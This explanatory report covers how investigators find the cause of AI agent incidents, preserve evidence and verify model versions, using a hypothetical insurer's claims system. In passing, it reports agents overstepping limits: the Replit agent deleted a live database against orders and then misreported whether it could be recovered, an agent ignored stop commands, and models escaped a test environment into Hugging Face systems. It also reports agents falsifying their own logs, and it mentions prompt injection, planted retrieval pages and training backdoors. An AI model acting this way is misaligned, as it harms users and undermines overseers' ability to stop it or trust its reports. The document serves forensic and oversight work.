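# Finding the cause of an AI incident: tampering, specification error or a changed world

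## Three explanations for one harm

When an AI system causes harm, incident investigators try to establish what it did and why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes its definition of an incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development: an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting and analysing such events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes this work as still at an early stage for AI, and separates the causal analysis of a single incident from the search for patterns across many.

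An investigator of a single incident usually faces three rival explanations: someone tampered with the system, its makers asked it for the wrong thing, or the world no longer matches the conditions they built it for.

### An insurer's claims system

In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI system to approve or deny 10,000 health claims a quarter. Human reviewers later recheck every decision against the policy. They find 500 wrongful denials (5% of claims) in the spring quarter and 1,100 (11%) in the summer quarter, an increase too large to be chance. Disputes of this general kind reach the courts. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) follows one that began in 2023.

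The core of the system is a language model. An outside developer holds its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs come close to the right answers. The insurer wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every claim. Policy documents and treatment guidelines sit in a retrieval store, a searchable collection from which software supplies the model with relevant pages. The whole system is an agent, a word that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses for software that lets a language model choose tools and act on what they return. This agent can request records, release a payment or send a denial letter without a person being involved.

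A patient claims for physiotherapy after knee surgery and receives a letter denying the claim because the file does not show that the treatment was medically necessary. One possible explanation is that somebody used a stolen staff login to add a page to the retrieval store, requiring a second surgeon's opinion for more than ten sessions. The system would then find the page, find no second opinion and deny the claim.

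The cause could instead be a specification error, with no break-in. At the start of the summer, the insurer rewrote the system prompt to tell the system to deny any claim with a supporting document missing, and began judging the system by money saved per claim. The patient's file lacks one minor form, so the system denies the claim, as instructed.

Or the insurer changed nothing, but the local hospitals switched to a new discharge form. The new form puts the surgeon's reasons in a part of the page that no test ever covered, so the system misses them and treats the file as containing none.

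The patient cannot tell which explanation is correct, because the letter is the same in all three. The central difficulty of the analysis, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), is that failures originating in the model, its inputs or the retrieval store may look similar from outside.

### What each explanation asserts

Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised act that changes what an AI system does by altering the system, its training data or its inputs. In May 2025, as Ezell and colleagues recount, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An edit like that is tampering if an employee made it without permission, but a specification error if a manager with the authority to approve it did so. The wording of the prompt is the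 same in both cases, so the investigator needs the record of who had permission to change it.

In a specification error, the system does what its makers trained or told it to do, but they asked for the wrong thing. If the system did well by the measure they gave it and people still came to harm, the measure is suspect. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering, is a plausible case. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have pushed the model toward flattery. Every specification leaves something out, though, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that incompleteness alone does not establish a dangerous defect. It says an investigator has to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of them before blaming the objective.

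World change means that conditions after deployment differ from those the system was built and tested for, without anyone attacking it. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, classes this kind of shift as an accidental failure, separate from failures that an adversary induces. To test for world change, the investigator asks whether the system would have behaved acceptably in the conditions it was built for. A "yes" is not enough to prove it, since the answer would also be "yes" for a sound system that fails only because somebody feeds it doctored documents. The investigator therefore has to rule out an attack as well.

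These three explanations leave out malfunction, in which a software bug, a hardware fault or a wrong setting makes the system do something nobody asked for. Suppose the insurer's document reader drops everything after page ten, and the surgeon's letter is on page twelve. Nobody attacked the system, the instructions were sensible and the hospitals still use the old form. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that falls back on generic advice whenever a cap on requests blocks its access to the order history. Malfunction has to be on the list from the start, because an investigator who considers only the other three and works by elimination will blame one of them for a bug. Malfunction differs from specification error in whether the system was set up as the insurer intended. Loading last year's policy by mistake is a malfunction, while deliberately choosing rules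 that are too strict is a specification error.

It is also possible that nothing in particular went wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want every investigation to keep a null hypothesis in which a faithfully working model produces a harmful output without any attack. The insurer's 500 wrongful denials in the spring may be the ordinary mistakes of an imperfect system. But the rise means that something changed, so a specification flaw present since launch cannot explain it alone. Either someone altered the specification, or something else changed and exposed the flaw.

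### Where the explanations overlap

The planted guideline is tampering, but a retrieval store that accepts a new page from any staff login, without a second person checking it, is also badly designed. Prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, also combines an attack with a design flaw. Ezell and colleagues list both the malicious text and the system's failure to filter its inputs as factors in a single incident. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) instead classes prompt injection as a failure of the environment, separate from the operator's own misconfigurations. AI Investigations, an open collection of guides for investigators, places it on the boundary between attacks on an AI system and attacks that use one.

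World change and specification error overlap in much the same way. On the old discharge forms, the reasons box contained text exactly when the surgeon had given reasons, so training on those files could not teach the system which of the two mattered. With the new form, one could be true without the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this pattern, in which several goals fit the training data equally well but diverge on new data. It treats the pattern as a property of the AI system, whose specification left the choice of goal open. On that view, the fault existed before the hospitals changed the form, and the change only exposed it.

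Someone could always have planned for the change or defended against the attack. If failing to do so counts as a specification error, every incident is one and the term stops being useful. It seems better to ask separately whether there was tampering, a specification error or a changed world, and to accept that the answer may be yes to two or three of them. Whether the insurer should have foreseen the new form is a separate question about fault.

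Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a borderline factor in whichever category best helps to identify a remedy. That is sensible for engineers, who need to know whether to lock the store, rewrite the prompt or retest on the new forms. It is riskier when the party choosing the category has something to lose, such as an insurer that would much rather report tampering by an intruder than a bad instruction. AI Investigations treats classification as the result of an investigation, which is safer.

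### When two causes are each enough

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in the English-speaking legal tradition. To apply it to a single claim, an investigator would remove the planted page from the store, change nothing else and run the claim again. If the system now pays, the page was a but-for cause of the denial.

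The but-for test runs into trouble when two causes are each sufficient for a harm, which philosophers call overdetermination. For example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. If either fire had been absent, the house would still have burned, so by the but-for test neither caused the loss. Courts have found that absurd. Kohn's *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* describes the classic American case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), in which sparks from a railway engine started one fire and nobody knew the origin of the other. The court still treated the railway as a cause.

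The insurer could easily be in the same position. The knee patient's file lacks a second opinion, which the planted page demands, and also lacks the minor form, which the new instruction demands. What happens when the investigator removes one or both depends on how the two combine:

| Planted page | New instruction | If either is enough | If denial takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| in place | in place | denies | denies |
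| removed | in place | denies | pays |
| in place | removed | denies | pays |
| removed | removed | pays | pays |

In the "either is enough" column, an investigator who removes only one suspected cause at a time will rule out both. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the same two structures with a forest fire, a lightning strike *L* and an arsonist *A*. If the rule is fire = *L* or *A*, neither is a but-for cause on its own. Only the pair passes the but-for test, and each member has a responsibility of one half. If the rule is fire = *L* and *A*, each is a but-for cause. A witness sees lightning, an arsonist and a burnt forest in both cases.

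The test can be repaired in several ways. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) allows the question under a contingency, such as whether the fire would have depended on the lightning if the arsonist had not dropped the match. It would have, so the lightning counts as a cause, and the match counts by the same reasoning. Legal theorists have proposed asking whether a factor is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. In practice, the investigator does much the same thing under either approach, removing the suspected causes one at a time and then together.

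Even the full table can be misleading. If the software rejected incomplete files before consulting the store, the planted page had no effect on this patient, yet the results of the removals would still match the "either is enough" column exactly. Investigators can distinguish the two situations only with a record of the order of events.

Across thousands of claims, the test has to compare rates, because an AI agent may decide the same case differently from one run to the next. Wang and colleagues compare how often harm follows when the suspected cause is present with how often it follows in a matched copy that lacks only that cause. At the spring rate, the insurer would have expected about 500 wrongful denials in the summer anyway, and nobody can tell from the letters which 600 are extra. Dividing the increase of six percentage points among causes requires both statistics on the claims and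 replay, which means running a preserved version again on recorded or edited inputs.

Liability is a separate matter, and the law on it is unsettled. Kohn reports a debate within the American Law Institute over whether a wrongdoer should still be liable when the other sufficient cause was innocent. The insurer would be in this situation if a planted page and a new hospital form were each enough to cause the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts mostly find no liability for two failures to act, such as not guarding the store and not testing new forms, if either would have been enough. Investigators making a finding of fact can avoid some of these difficulties by naming contributing factors, which are conditions that made the harm more likely or worse, whether or not each was enough by itself.

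### Why incident catalogues do not supply the odds

Public catalogues of incidents might show which explanation is most likely, which would help to know before investigating. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, sorted by how each event came to light.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
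|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Failures without an adversary make up 19% of all the records but 47% of the 184 records with real harm. Wang and colleagues built a separate catalogue of 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and 62 of its 72 cases of real-world harm (86%) had no attacker. Much of the gap between 47% and 86% probably comes from different inclusion rules. Wang and colleagues included only incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm, whereas the Registry also covers cases in which the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output.

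The figures of 19%, 47% and 86% are each correct for what they count, but none is a base rate, the frequency of a cause among all failures of deployed systems like the insurer's. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this. Their records sample what people publish, one independent research site supplies the largest block, and a campaign with thousands of victims can count once. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. An unpublicized rise in an insurer's wrongful denials might never enter such a catalogue, and the Registry's rules exclude older, non-generative software that decides eligibility. The "no adversary" category also combines specification error, world change and malfunction, which the insurer needs to tell apart. The catalogues are good reason to take ordinary failure seriously from the first day, but they don't provide a starting figure for the calculation.

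### What the investigator can reach

An investigator's access determines how many of these explanations they can test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced them, and usually only the developer has it. Grey-box access covers the deployment records, including logs, system prompts, the retrieval store and traces of the agent's actions, but not the weights or the training data. The insurer has this level of access, which is the most common. A regulator or a patient's lawyer typically begins with black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. Real cases can fall between these levels. For example, an investigator may have the logs but not the prompts.

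Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer links the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the harm is systematic, but not whether it comes from the model or its inputs. Real white-box work may be less decisive than this example suggests, because methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the results indicators, not automatic proof of cause.

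For the claims system, the insurer's staff can find the planted page, read the new instruction and compare the old forms with the new, but they cannot rule out that someone altered the weights. The developer can check the weights but may never have seen a discharge form. A regulator with only the claims and the letters can establish that wrongful denials rose but can learn little about why. Delay makes the regulator's task harder. In the example of the financial firm, the regulator learns that the developer has already updated the model.

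## Preserving the evidence before it changes

By the time an investigator arrives, the AI system that did the harm may no longer exist in the same form. Logs expire, staff edit the retrieval store and the developer replaces the model. Preserving evidence therefore has to start in the first hours, while other people are still trying to stop the harm, and the two jobs can conflict. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for whoever is on duty when an AI agent does damage, covers the first four hours. It draws on public accounts of real incidents and adapts ordinary investigative practice, but its maintainers say that it still needs testing in the field. In condensed form, the procedure is:

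1. Write down the time, in UTC, at which you became aware of the harm. Legal deadlines run from that moment.
2. Work out whether the harm is continuing. People come first, then data that nobody can restore, then money, then reputation.
3. Stop the harm with the mildest measure that works.
4. Copy the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest.
5. Compute a hash (a digital fingerprint) of every copied file, and log who did what, when and why.
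6. Leave the system otherwise unchanged, with no patches, updates or tidying of settings.

### Stopping an agent without erasing its context

An agent's working knowledge of a task is in its context window, the text that its software assembles and passes to the model at each step. For the insurer's agent, this text consists of the system prompt, the claim, any pages from the retrieval store and the results of earlier actions. Unless the software saves the text, it exists only in the memory of a running process and is lost when the process ends. Because this text is often the only record of why the agent acted, switching the machine off immediately can destroy the best evidence.

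AI Investigations ranks four ways of stopping an agent, from the least destructive to the most:

| Measure | What it stops | What survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Actions through the accounts concerned | The process and all its memory | Any credential that responders overlook still works |
| Disconnect the network | All contact with the outside | The process and its local memory | The agent keeps running and its context may change |
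| Suspend the process | All activity in that process | Its memory, frozen | Tasks running elsewhere continue |
| Kill the process | The process itself | Only what the software saved | The unsaved context is gone |

Revoking credentials at the service that issued them is usually the best first step, because it works whether or not the agent responds to instructions. The agent's own stop command is less reliable. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw kept deleting a Meta employee's email despite repeated stop commands, until the employee killed the process at the machine. The usual explanation is that the agent lost its instruction not to act during compaction, in which software shortens the older text in a context window to save space. But this is the employee's own reconstruction, which nobody else has examined, and killing the process would have erased the live context that could have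 confirmed or refuted it.

The insurer can withdraw the credentials its agent uses to release payments and send letters, and have staff decide claims by hand. A complete stop would also delay the claims that the system gets right, so a milder measure may do less harm. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests switching an agent's tools to read-only or requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and recommends keeping containment reversible. Suspending the process would preserve only the state of the agent software, which the insurer runs, because the model runs on the developer's side.

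Stopping the process does not always end the incident, because an agent may have scheduled tasks, started other agents or created accounts that remain active after it stops. Responders therefore need a list of every account, key and permission it held, and AI Investigations warns that operators routinely underestimate what they granted. If the harm continues and nothing milder works, killing the process is the right choice, and physical danger to people always outweighs the evidence. Even then, photographing the screen and noting the time and who made the decision will preserve some evidence.

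### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, copying the shortest-lived evidence first: the processor and memory, then disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-step order for AI systems, modelled on RFC 3227, an established guideline for collecting digital evidence.

| Step | Evidence | What it contains | What recovery depends on |
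|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory | Calculations in progress on the chips that run the model | Instruments installed before the incident |
| 2 | Assembled context window | The full text that the model received | Software that logs or intercepts it |
| 3 | Traffic in transit | Requests, responses and tool calls on their way | Network capture that is already running |
| 4 | Host memory | The working state of the agent software | A memory image, and tools that can interpret it |
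| 5 | Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Whether anyone switched logging on |
| 6 | Retrieval store | Documents and their search index | A snapshot before the next edit |
| 7 | Agent traces and memory | Saved actions and accumulated notes | Whether the agent software keeps them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | The trained model | Access, which the developer controls |
| 9 | Training data and lineage | The data and process that produced the model | Access, which the developer controls |

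The order applies only to evidence that an investigator can reach and has the skill to collect. AI Investigations tells responders to skip copying a process's memory if they don't know how, since learning would use up the hour.

The insurer learns of its problem late, from a recheck of a quarter's decisions. By then, steps 1 to 4 are impossible for nearly every claim. The context window for the knee patient's claim disappeared soon after the agent sent the letter, unless the insurer's software logged it. Saving the logs is urgent because many providers keep them for 30 days or less, according to AI Investigations. It advises sending the provider a preservation request on the first day, naming the account and the period.

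Suppose the developer keeps its logs for 30 days and the summer quarter lasts 92. When the quarter ends, only the logs from its last 30 days remain. If the 1,100 wrongful denials were spread evenly, those logs would cover about 360 of them, and each day's delay would lose about 12 more. The missing logs would include those from the start of the summer, when the insurer rewrote its system prompt, which would be the most useful for a before-and-after comparison.

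Some evidence is outside the system. Patients have the denial letters, hospitals have the original discharge forms, and other services the agent used have their own records. Memories fade within days, so AI Investigations recommends that staff write their accounts separately, before comparing notes and if possible before reading the agent's outputs.

### Showing that a copy is genuine

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string, so anyone who recomputes the hash later can tell whether the file has changed. A chain of custody records who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. For the retrieval store, a technician would copy everything to storage that nobody can overwrite, hash the copy, and write down the time and the reason. Analysts would then work only on a second copy.

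A hash that only the insurer holds may not convince a patient's lawyer, since the insurer could edit the file and compute a new hash. If the insurer sent the hash to the regulator on the day it copies the file, any later edit would be detectable, and no patient's records would be disclosed.

Hashing shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone copied it. If the intruder deleted the planted page in September, an October snapshot of the store will be authentic but won't contain the page. The investigator would then need the store's edit history or an older backup. AI agents have also falsified, or tried to falsify, their own records (AI Investigations and Greenblatt, 2026), so an investigator should find out early which logs the agent could write to.

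Custody is harder to maintain when evidence passes between organisations or keeps changing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe both problems as unsolved. The insurer can vouch only for its snapshot of the store, and the developer only for its copy of the weights. Combining these into one account of a single claim requires matching times and identifiers across both sets of records.

### The agent's account of itself

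In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit order to make no changes. It then told its user that it had "panicked", and wrongly said that the database could not be restored to an earlier state. AI Investigations keeps a file on the case but lists no published investigation.

A language model explains its behaviour as it writes any other text, by generating words that fit the context. The explanation may be correct, but its fluency is not evidence that it is. A person might say they "panicked" after deleting a database, so the model's use of the word establishes nothing about the cause. The claim about the rollback was more dangerous, because anyone who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Someone has to check the backups or attempt the rollback to find out whether it is possible.

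AI Investigations treats everything an agent outputs as an artefact, like a log file, and never as testimony. The output is evidence that the agent produced those words at that moment, but not that they are true. The playbook also advises against asking an agent why it acted during the first hours, because each question and answer adds text to the context window, which changes the evidence, and a confident answer can influence what witnesses remember. Investigators can question a preserved copy later, during replay. Responders can still tell the agent to stop, once and on the record, while they revoke its credentials, because whether it complies is also evidence.

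### Evidence that only the developer can reach

The shortest-lived evidence is often available only to someone who arranged to record it beforehand. Weights and training data last much longer and are often the best evidence of poisoning, but they usually stay with the developer. The party that first suffers the harm is therefore often the least able to explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this consequence of the order of volatility the volatility-reachability inversion.

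An incident in July 2026 shows how much can depend on the developer's cooperation. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an outside inquiry into what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report. That assurance is useful, but readers cannot check it.

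According to The Decoder, METR has since said that for a fuller investigation, investigators should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For an even more thorough inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The insurer could not demand any of this unless its contract or the law allowed it, so on the first day it should at least ask the developer in writing to keep the model that was running in the summer.

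### Tying an output to a version

Suppose the regulator runs the knee patient's claim through the system again in November, and this time the system approves it. Somebody may have removed the planted page or restored the old prompt, or the developer may have updated the model without telling anyone or changing its name. The regulator would then have tested a different system from the one that denied the claim, and would learn little about why it was denied.

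To close this gap, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed output and the version that produced it. The link would cover the model, its settings, the state of the retrieval store and the software that served the request. A version name in a log is not enough, because it is only a label reported by the provider. Without attestation, an investigator with black-box access has to assume that the model under test is the one that caused the harm.

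Attestation would identify the old version of a model, so that nobody could pass off a test of the new version as a test of the old one. It would not recover the old version if the developer had deleted it, and a useful investigation needs that version too. Even a perfect copy may not give the same answer twice, because language models often generate text partly at random.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field still lacks attestation. For now, an investigator can record the exact model name, version, service address and settings on the first day. AI Investigations warns that within weeks it becomes impossible to establish what was running.

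### Recovering a model from memory

A stored copy of a model may be encrypted, held abroad or out of date. Outdated copies are most serious for models that keep learning after deployment, because each device ends up with weights that exist nowhere else. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) showed that an investigator can sometimes recover such a model from the memory of the machine running it.

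The tool AiP starts from copies of the computer's main memory and of the memory on its graphics processor, which often holds the model's weights. The weights are stored in consecutive blocks, with no markers between layers. AiP finds the top-level model object in main memory and follows its links to a description of each layer's size and shape. It uses those descriptions to pick out the right blocks, then rebuilds the model as a running copy on the investigator's machine. In tests, AiP recovered all 30 models with 100% accuracy. The largest had about 94 million parameters.

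The researchers also tested whether having the weights helps to detect an attack. In a simulated investigation of a self-driving car that had misread a traffic sign, they gave image models a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They planted it by mixing poisoned images into the data used for the models' further training. A black-box detection method ran for between 41 and 58 hours and missed the backdoor in every poisoned model. A white-box method, applied to the recovered copies, found it every time in about an hour and a half, with four false alarms across the experiment. Recovering and restarting a model took up to six hours more. The comparison used only one method of each kind, so the gap might be smaller with others.

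AiP would not help the insurer much, because it needs memory images from the machine that runs the model, and that machine belongs to the developer. A cooperative developer could hand over its stored weights instead, unless the model had gone on learning. The test models were also far smaller than today's language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters spread over many chips. Two years after AiP, Dehghantanha and Homayoun still call recovering accelerator memory largely aspirational with current tools. They add that software for interpreting an agent's state in ordinary memory is not yet well developed. AI Investigations lists the lack of any standard for preserving an agent's session as an open problem.

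### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the law sets some deadlines for this work. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authorities. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. That could be the insurer itself, even though another company made the model. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permissible dates, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, are:

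- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It has to show a link between the system and the harm. The insurer could support that link from the rechecked decisions alone, without yet knowing whether the cause was tampering, a specification error or a changed world.

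After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The article does not prescribe a method, but it forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until the provider has informed the authorities. The insurer could therefore test the removal of the planted page on a copy, but should not delete it from the live store as a test. Because the rule covers investigations, it does not obviously prevent a provider from revoking credentials to stop ongoing harm. AI Investigations recommends leaving the system unaltered in every case, even where the Act does not apply.

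Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act a few days earlier, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but did not change the date for Article 73. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

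Article 73 may have little practical force before December 2027, however, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They also include the duties to build in automatic logging and to keep the logs, so the duty to investigate applies before the duty to keep much of the evidence. For systems already in service when the postponed sections take effect, the Act's high-risk rules will apply only if the design later changes significantly, with an exception for systems intended for public authorities. An insurer whose claims system went live in 2026 might therefore never have to file a report under Article 73.

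Guidance is also late. The European Commission published a draft and a reporting template in September 2025, but the final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) in July 2026. A separate code of practice covers incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models.

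The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office to order a company to keep data and documents, which would help with expiring logs. This power covers AI systems in very large online platforms, and systems whose model and application come from the same company or group. The insurer built its claims system on another company's model, so its regulator would probably need another legal basis to make the developer keep the summer's logs.

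## Checking that the system that ran was the one approved

Once the evidence is preserved, the investigator can compare the exact weights, instructions, settings and tools of the system that ran with those approved for use. Any difference is a possible cause of the harm. If everything matches, nobody swapped or edited a component after approval, and the investigator can turn to the inputs, the objective and the outside world.

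The comparison depends on a record of what the insurer approved. If its approval form names only "the developer's current model", there is nothing to compare the system that ran with, because the developer decides which model is current.

### Comparing the versions item by item

| Item | What to compare | What an investigator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes of the files that the servers loaded | A correct file on disk while the servers run another copy |
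| System prompt | The full text as the model received it | Text that software adds after the approved prompt |
| Sampling settings | The values in each request | Provider defaults that apply when a request omits a value |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool's code, and what its credentials allowed | A tool with the same name and new behaviour |
| Retrieval store | The documents, the search index and the search settings | Unchanged documents that a rebuilt index ranks differently |
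| Routing | Which server and model handled each request | A substitute model that takes over only at busy times |
| Hardware and numerical libraries | Chip type, software versions and number format | A fault that affects only one type of chip |

Sampling settings control how a model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word. The most important setting is temperature. At higher temperatures, the model more often picks something other than the most likely token. The number format matters because providers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly changes its answers.

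A system can pass this comparison and still be badly designed. If a manager approved the insurer's new instruction to deny incomplete claims, the instruction is part of the approved version and the system would pass with it. The planted page in the retrieval store would fail the comparison because nobody approved it.

### What a matching hash proves

If the developer hashed the weights on the day of approval and the file on its servers in the summer gives the same hash, the two files are identical for practical purposes, so nobody retrained, compressed or edited it in between. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) considered hashes more reliable than watermarks (hidden patterns that identify a model) because people can forge watermarks.

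But the hash covers only the file. The server may have loaded a different copy, or quantized the weights after loading them. The prompt, tools and retrieval store need separate hashes. The recorded hash also has to date from before the incident and have been stored where a suspect could not edit it. A matching hash also doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the approved weights.

A hash mismatch doesn't always mean the model changed, since saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. The developer can check for this by loading both files and comparing the weights.

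*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses using a trusted execution environment to show which model file produced the answers. This protected area of a processor can produce a record of the software and weights loaded into it, which a customer can check against published hashes. That would give investigators much of the version attestation they now lack. In a test with a small model, the protection slowed output by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and providers would have to agree to use it.

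### Why a correct copy can give a different answer

An investigator with the right weights might rerun the knee patient's claim and still get a different letter, even with random sampling switched off. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can decide which one the model outputs, and that token affects the rest of the text.

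An investigator can't treat a different answer as proof of a different model, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, run 1,000 times on the same input with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, the outputs never matched exactly.

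Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by having the provider and the checker share a seed, the number that determines the random choices. In their tests, the checker then predicted more than 98% of tokens correctly. Where a token differs, the checker measures how far its score fell below the expected token's, then averages over many tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly. Small changes in temperature were harder to detect when the honest servers used two types of chip. The developer could apply the method to the insurer's saved outputs if the seeds had been saved too. The insurer could not apply it, because the checker needs the model's weights.

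### Testing an interface without the weights

An investigator with only black-box access can still test whether an interface answers as the claimed model would. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the method on which much later work builds:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 passages for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten reference answers per prompt, from a trusted copy of the model or from the same interface at an earlier date.
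3. Collect as many answers from the interface under test, with the same settings.
4. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token.
5. Calculate D = R + T − 2B. R is the average similarity between two reference answers, T between two test answers, and B between one of each.
6. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate D, many times over. The share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

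If both sets come from the same model, R, T and B are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two test answers at 15, and a reference answer and a test answer at 11. Then D = 12 + 15 − 22 = 5. If 10 shuffles in 1,000 give a D of 5 or more, the p-value is 1%, and the investigator can conclude that the two sets probably came from different sources.

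In simulations with known alterations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, with false alarms limited to 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran these endpoints and claimed that each served one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

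The test can't show why the 11 endpoints differed. Quantization, a mistaken setting or a different model could each be responsible.

The insurer would mainly struggle to find reference answers. The model's developer doesn't publish the weights, so the insurer would need answers collected through the same interface before the summer. If it had run 25 invented claims ten times each on the day of approval, it could have repeated them in August. Otherwise, it would have to rely on whatever spring logs survive.

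### Newer tests and their error rates

Quantization is often the hardest change to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the interface and ranks it among 100 answers from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. The test reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, but almost never detected 8-bit quantization in two of three models. The paper also traces a false alarm in another test, Model Equality Testing, to a service that left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the rate at which that test flagged the service from 100% to 21%.

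Some interfaces also return log probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and tracked these numbers. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of mostly small alterations, their method had an AUC of 0.915, while Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.670 and cost about a thousand times as much. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

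Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts where the model's top two tokens are almost tied, then sends them at the lowest available temperature. If the model's scores for two tokens differ by d, the odds of it picking the higher-scoring one over the other are e^(d/T), where T is the temperature. For d = 0.01, the odds are 1.01 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 to 1 at 0.001. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can therefore make the model almost always pick one of two tokens that were about equally likely before.

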